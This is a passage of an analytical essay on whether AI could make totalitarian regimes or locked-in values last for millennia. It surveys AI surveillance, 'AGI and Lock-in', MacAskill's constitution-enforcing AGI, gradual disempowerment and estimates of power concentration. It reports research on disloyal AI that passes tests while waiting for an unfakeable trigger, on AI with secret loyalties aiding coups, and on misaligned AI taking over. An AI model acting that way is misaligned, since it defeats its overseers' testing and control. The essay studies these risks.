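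One researcher who commented on the first version thought 1 in 30,000 was too low and argued that a regime need not control everything to matter. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. Today's autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25 percent of the world's economic output, and a coalition of them might keep a similar share of humanity's future. The researcher put the chance of a totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controlling a substantial part of the future at perhaps more than 1 percent. Another commenter replied that today's autocracies share no ideology and would probably fall out once they had no common opponent.

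Clare partly agrees with the objection, writing that a regime entrenched in one great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. But his calculation requires the regime to have a decisive advantage over rivals, so it largely leaves this case out. Whether such a regime would be an existential catastrophe depends on how bad it is. A regime that wasted a quarter of humanity's future would cause a loss well short of the 50 percent that Greaves would accept as a threshold. But if it filled that quarter with vast suffering, the loss could be far greater, because that part of the future would be worse than nothing.

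### What AI does for rulers today

Caplan wrote before any government could test its officials' loyalty by machine. Some governments have now begun to try something similar. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarizes an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that dictators need police, censors and administrators but can't trust them, and that the most capable are the most dangerous. Dictators therefore usually promote loyal mediocrities and put up with bad government. AI offers a way to avoid this tradeoff, because a ruler could use it to monitor subordinates or replace them.

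China's Zero Trust system compared records across over 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or favoring relatives. It worked well enough to alarm the officials it exposed, and local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from them. This is the closest present-day parallel to the party screening that Caplan feared, and the party's own staff defeated it. But Zero Trust screened for corruption, which many officials had reason to protect. A search for political disloyalty might meet less resistance, since few officials would dare to oppose it openly.

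Governments have gone less far in replacing people with AI. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters aren't real people and so can't be arrested. Such presenters also can't decide to protest, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign. Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government operations to AI agents within two years. These are statements of intent, and governments often miss such targets.

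Gunitsky and Schneier argue that automation also creates a new dependence on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems. The ruler can't judge their work, and they could decide which threats the ruler hears about, or delay warnings for a few hours during a coup. The Russian government seems to value such people, since it offered computer specialists deferments from conscription and subsidized mortgages when they began leaving in 2022. Most autocracies will also have to rent their best AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will run the Emirates' giant new data center, and in June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month.

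How long this weakness lasts depends on how long AI systems need human engineers. Gunitsky expects that need to continue for the foreseeable future, but reports that a prominent AI researcher told him otherwise. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025) considers an AI workforce loyal only to the head of an institution, which would remove much of the ruler's need for trustworthy people. It also considers AI systems with secret loyalties, which would again expose the ruler to disloyalty, in a form that is harder to detect.

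Political scientists disagree about the officials who remain. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) fears that autocrats will use AI to root out those who leak, stall or refuse to cooperate. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) points out that even when a regime can see dissent, the people it relies on to suppress it can still shirk or defect.

Predicting who will rebel is harder than watching people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that no amount of data or engineering will remove what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A government has to decide how suspicious someone must look before it acts, and it will punish many harmless people and provoke anger if the threshold is too low, or miss real opponents if it is too high.

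Real threats are hard to identify mostly because they are rare. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 serious organizers, and a detection system flags 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. The police get a list of about 101,000 names, of which 990 are correct. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only one person in 10,000, which would cut the false alarms to about 1,000. But if it also caught only half the organizers, it would miss 500 of them.

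Anastasopoulos and Lian say that China swings between the two errors, citing the end of its "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced harsh lockdowns for nearly three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on December 7 the government abruptly eased the rules. This is weak evidence about predictive AI because lockdowns were a public health policy, though it does show a government retreating from overly strict enforcement. The dilemma also matters less to a ruler who doesn't mind punishing the innocent. Stalin's police made enormous numbers of false accusations, and by Caplan's account they never endangered his rule.

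Democracies use similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems across ten stages, from initial idea to current use. The systems were Flock Safety's license-plate readers in the United States, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain, SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands, Lavender in Israel, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China and Sfera in Russia. They found features that enable repression in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Governments pooled administrative records for policing or political punishment, laws failed to deter misuse, and staff ignored the safeguards that were supposed to keep humans in charge.

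The study covered six systems, chosen partly because public documents in English described them, so it can't show how common this is. It is also better evidence of how a totalitarian regime might arise than of how long it would last. A democracy that turned totalitarian would already have some of the tools it needed, but its opponents would have new tools too. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes AI as a crucial instrument of repression, but also as a way for activists to organize and expose corruption.

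### From decades to millennia

Dictatorships of all kinds seem to be lasting longer. Democracy Digest reports an analysis by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright in which the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted nearly 25 years since. They link the change to digital technology. Caplan's thousand years is still about forty times as long as the recent figure.

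The totalitarian cases give a similar impression. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, the Soviet Union 36 until Stalin's death, China 27 until Mao's, and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia 4. North Korea has lasted 78 so far. That makes 157 years of totalitarian rule and four endings, or about 2.5 percent a year. If that rate applied to a future regime, its chance of surviving t years would be

exp(−0.0255 × t)

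For a thousand years, this comes to about 1 in 100 billion.

That number is not reassuring, because it assumes that a world regime would face the same dangers as those five did. Foreign armies ended two of the four, and if Caplan is right, comparison with freer countries did much to end the other two. A world government would face neither. Nobody knows what its yearly risk of ending would be, but if it were ten times lower than for those five regimes, the government would have an 8 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If it were a hundred times lower, the chance would be 78 percent.

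Observing more regimes of ordinary length would add little evidence about whether one could last a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a regime would need a yearly risk of ending below about 0.07 percent. Confirming a risk that low with 95 percent confidence would take more than 4,000 years of observed totalitarian rule in which no regime ended. North Korea's survival for 78 years is also weak evidence, because it would be unsurprising at very different levels of risk. A regime with a 1 percent yearly risk has a 46 percent chance of lasting 78 years, and one with a 0.1 percent risk has a 92 percent chance. Their chances of lasting a thousand years are about 1 in 22,000 and 37 percent.

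## The technical argument that AI could keep a regime or its values in place

Foreign armies, unreliable successors and the example of freer countries brought down the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, so a regime that faced none of these might last far longer. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make such a regime possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

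They call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes is realistically possible afterwards. Human extinction is one example. A permanent dystopia would usually involve value lock-in. Before value lock-in, powerful people or institutions might come to hold many different values. Afterwards, all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any will adopt others.

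Ord described lock-in as making key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it is unclear who would have to be unable to change them. For example, a ruler might be able to change course but never want to. They admit that their own definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and remains open to persuasion.

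### Storing a goal and keeping to it

Founders have always had trouble passing on exactly what they wanted. The people who wrote the Bible, for example, recorded too little of their thinking for us to know how they would have resolved a dilemma created by new technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind and question it. That mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length.

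Error correction would keep the stored mind exact. If a computer stores three copies of each bit, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100 million. Calculations can be protected in the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. For a calculation of w steps, the total work, including this repetition, grows only in proportion to w × log(w).

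These figures assume that errors are independent, just as Rodriguez's calculation assumed that the fates of survivor groups are. But a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also need copies in many places. Suppose it has ten sites, each with a 1 percent chance of destruction in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of each year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year at some point in a billion years is about 1 in 100 billion. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack would seriously threaten all the copies.

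The institution also needs AI systems that pursue the stored goal. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had solved the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that reliably does what its controllers intend. But they think a dominant institution could manage with an easier version, in which AI of about human ability would be enough. The institution could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. It could also spend years studying how its systems work, and their values would only have to be close to the founders'. A founder might well choose one slightly imperfect handover to an AI over an endless series of handovers to human heirs.

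If nobody solves even the easier version, ordinary politics might not continue. Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would be more likely to end up ruling the world, so humanity could avoid a permanent human tyranny and still lose its future.

The values of an AI that was loyal at first might also change, because it has to keep learning about the world and its values may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. To limit this, the institution could frequently reset most systems to a state it had already tested. If a system needed long experience to do its job, less experienced copies could supervise it. For important decisions, the institution could consult fresh copies of the original AI.

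An institution could also test its AI systems in simulated crises, but a disloyal AI might behave well in every test and wait for a signal that the testers couldn't fake. That signal could be the factors of a particular enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI closely whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and using tools to read its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a determined institution could make its AI transparent enough for this to work.

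A vote among many copies of an AI system removes random changes, but an argument that converts one copy may convert them all. Finnveden and colleagues' crude answer is that an institution that feared an idea could stop its systems from considering it. If the institution ruled the world, it could stop everyone else too, even by ending philosophy or all technological progress. This is why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, where complete stagnation would not destroy it.

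### An AGI that enforces a constitution

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the argument with an imaginary power that dominates the world and wants to fix its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. It builds its police and military robots to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building robots that don't, and to refer unclear cases to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and reloads the original from time to time to check that the goals of the systems in use haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

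Suppose the constitution reserves public office for members of one party. Three hundred years later, someone asks whether a digital copy of a dead member may hold office, a case the founders never considered. The AGI in daily use says yes. The government starts a hundred copies of the original AGI, gives them different summaries of the case, and lets them discuss it. If nearly all of them say no, the government concludes that the AGI in daily use has drifted and resets it. If their answers depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, the government can refuse the application and avoid the question in future.

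A slanted summary could mislead the copies, though they could also help decide how to brief one another. A mistake in the original training would be harder to catch, because every later check compares a system with that same original. If the AGI had learned a slightly wrong reading of the constitution, it might enforce that reading for millions of years, which would defeat the founders' aims without making their subjects any freer.

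A government could use the same methods to protect elections or basic rights. For example, the constitution could block every source of change except voting, so citizens could still change the government but nobody could abolish the vote.

### Keeping out disasters and rivals

Ord puts the chance that a natural disaster causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk never changed, a civilization would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilization should do better, because diseases wouldn't infect it and it could survive the dust from an asteroid or a supervolcano by using energy that doesn't depend on sunlight. It could probably also deflect most asteroids.

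Human opponents would have few ways to hurt a regime that didn't need them. If AI systems did the fighting and the engineering, soldiers couldn't refuse to fire and rulers would no longer depend on engineers. To stop active resistance, the regime could assign one AGI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. They also report that computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the annual cost would fall to about $19 trillion after twenty years.

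They suspect that a dominant regime could manage with much less. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. They are most doubtful about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralized. They also make an exception for alien civilizations, which might be stronger than the regime, but they don't expect humanity to meet any for billions of years.

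The steps of the argument depend on different conditions:

| Step | Needs solved alignment? | Needs one dominant power? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing goals exactly | No | No |
| Building AGI that pursues them | Yes | No, but it makes the problem easier |
| Checking later systems for drift | Yes, since the checkers must be loyal | Only to suppress dangerous ideas everywhere |
| Preventing rebellion and attack | Yes | Yes, or a lasting balance between powers |

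Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid but are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show they have found every way values might change. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

### Immortal rulers, designed citizens and binding treaties

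MacAskill adds that advanced technology might help a regime avoid change by ending aging, or by letting its ruler continue as a digital mind. He imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness.

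Immortality might also matter less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending aging would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most lose power before they would die of old age. But Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, so a longer life could matter much more for a ruler who had already dealt with coups and invasions.

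A regime could also design its citizens. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of the dictatorship. The regime would not need surveillance or terror, so it need not be totalitarian. In Ord's terms, it would be closer to a desired dystopia than to an enforced one.

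This could happen without a dictator. If moral progress depends on new generations rejecting some of what their parents believed, a well-meaning society could end that progress by making sure its children agreed with their parents. People might also make their own beliefs unchangeable. A religious believer might choose to become incapable of doubt, and social pressure might lead many others to make their opposition to some hated view permanent.

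Lock-in could also happen without a single dominant power. Two rival powers could sign a treaty and verify that every military and police AI in both countries would enforce it, provided that each side could inspect the other's AI well enough to trust it. They might do so for a good reason, such as preventing a war, but the treaty might also protect both governments from change.

None of these technologies has to be ready when a regime first takes power. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be confident of ruling for only 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

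Whether leaders can stay in power indefinitely depends on how fast their yearly risk of losing it falls. Suppose they have a 90 percent chance of getting through each period, and the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the last. Seven periods add up to 1,270 years, and the leaders have a 48 percent chance of lasting that long. Their chance of lasting a million years is about 17 percent, and over longer spans it keeps falling towards zero. But if the risk per period also halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, they have an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

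### Whether the effects would wash out

Many people doubt that anything done today, short of causing or preventing extinction, could predictably affect the very distant future. Empires, religions and technologies have changed constantly, and the effects of any one event seem to fade over time. On this view, the effects of even a world tyranny would eventually fade, as those of ancient dynasties have.

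MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in a slot. Rulers have lost control because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, faced foreign rivals and had to cope with new inventions. Technology could remove the first two causes, and the last would disappear once people had invented nearly everything they could. Foreign rivals would no longer matter if one power dominated, or if defense became much easier than attack.

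MacAskill also denies that extinction is a special case. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually, and that even if none did, there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly determine who lives here, so anyone who thinks it valuable must already believe that some civilizations would be better than others over the long run. This reply answers people who care about extinction for the sake of the distant future, but someone who doubts all long-range predictions could accept it and become less sure about the value of preventing extinction too.

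MacAskill has to show only that some events could have lasting effects, even if the effects of most events fade. In MacAskill's personal judgment, about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had earlier made lock-in part of an argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post usually dated to 2021, he called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". It was supported only by informal notes by Riedel, not by a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing technical argument.

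Finnveden and colleagues' argument did less to answer Karnofsky's other doubt, which concerned competition. Technology could plausibly end aging and domestic disorder, but digital societies could still attack one another. This might stop if one country gained a huge early lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. Karnofsky didn't claim to know that any of these would happen. Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume a dominant power, so their argument shows what such a power could do but not whether one would arise.

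### A lasting bad outcome without a dictator

Continued competition might also close off alternative futures. Karnofsky thought it could fill the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings, which might do little except compete for resources. This outcome might be impossible to stop, even though nobody would have chosen it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how something similar could begin on Earth. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to work, govern and create. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, companies and governments will face pressure to replace people, and those that refuse will lose out to competitors. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated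 or content.

People would presumably notice and might try to use politics to protect their jobs and incomes. But companies that had grown rich from AI could spend the money influencing politicians and public opinion, which would help them grow richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and government could reinforce one another until they became effectively irreversible, an outcome they regard as an existential catastrophe.

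This would resemble Ord's undesired dystopia. It requires neither a stored constitution nor a plan to seize power. Solving alignment in the narrow sense might not prevent it, since AI systems could faithfully serve companies and governments that had stopped serving people. But it does seem to require continued competition. A world authority strong enough to end that competition could also halt the drift toward dystopia, but it would have much of the power that makes deliberate lock-in possible.

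The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if people lose influence, humanity loses its future. People with little influence might still live well if the institutions that replaced them had good enough goals, and a society that noticed early might keep control of the institutions that mattered most. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why this would be hard but don't show that it is impossible.

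### The chance that a few people end up in control

Power today is much more dispersed than the lock-in scenarios assume. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. AI could concentrate power through an ordinary coup as well as through conquest. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems could be openly or secretly loyal to one leader, and that a few people might get exclusive access to systems capable of helping them take over. Their proposed remedies include rules on legitimate uses of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several groups the means to stop a coup.

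In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, Stefan Torges estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that developers solve alignment in time. Torges attributes most of the risk to heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which Torges puts at 2 to 10 percent, and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Torges gives routes involving company leaders only about 8 percent in total, mainly because a company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

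The total is the sum of the midpoints of wide ranges, which combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. One input affects nearly every route: the 70 percent chance Torges gives that some country gains enough of an advantage to defeat or dominate all the others. Lowering it to 35 percent would roughly halve the total. Someone who gave only even odds that both starting assumptions would hold would get about 12 percent from these scenarios, before adding any risk from other scenarios.

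Control by a few people would not in itself be a dystopia. Under Torges's definition, a group has control if it can set civilization's long-term course and nobody has the power to remove it. Such a group might restore democracy, or set good goals for its AI systems and step back. MacAskill agrees that a dictator could later give up power, but doesn't think anyone should rely on it. People who seize power are more likely than most to be cruel or narcissistic, and an unchallenged ruler never has to listen to critics. A small group would probably also bring fewer moral views to its decisions. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes both costs and benefits of diversity. One benefit is that people with different values can make compromises that suit them all.

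Torges's 23 percent isn't directly comparable to Caplan's 5 percent or Clare's 0.3 percent for lasting totalitarianism. It includes benevolent rulers and dictators whose citizens need no policing, and it assumes that the necessary technology arrives and works. It leaves out gradual disempowerment and any totalitarian party whose ruling circle has 25 members or more. Turning it into a risk of stable totalitarianism would require three estimates that Torges doesn't give: the chance that both assumptions hold, the chance that the group rules as totalitarians and continues to do so, and the risk from the totalitarian regimes the figure leaves out. One would multiply the 23 percent by the first two and then add the third.
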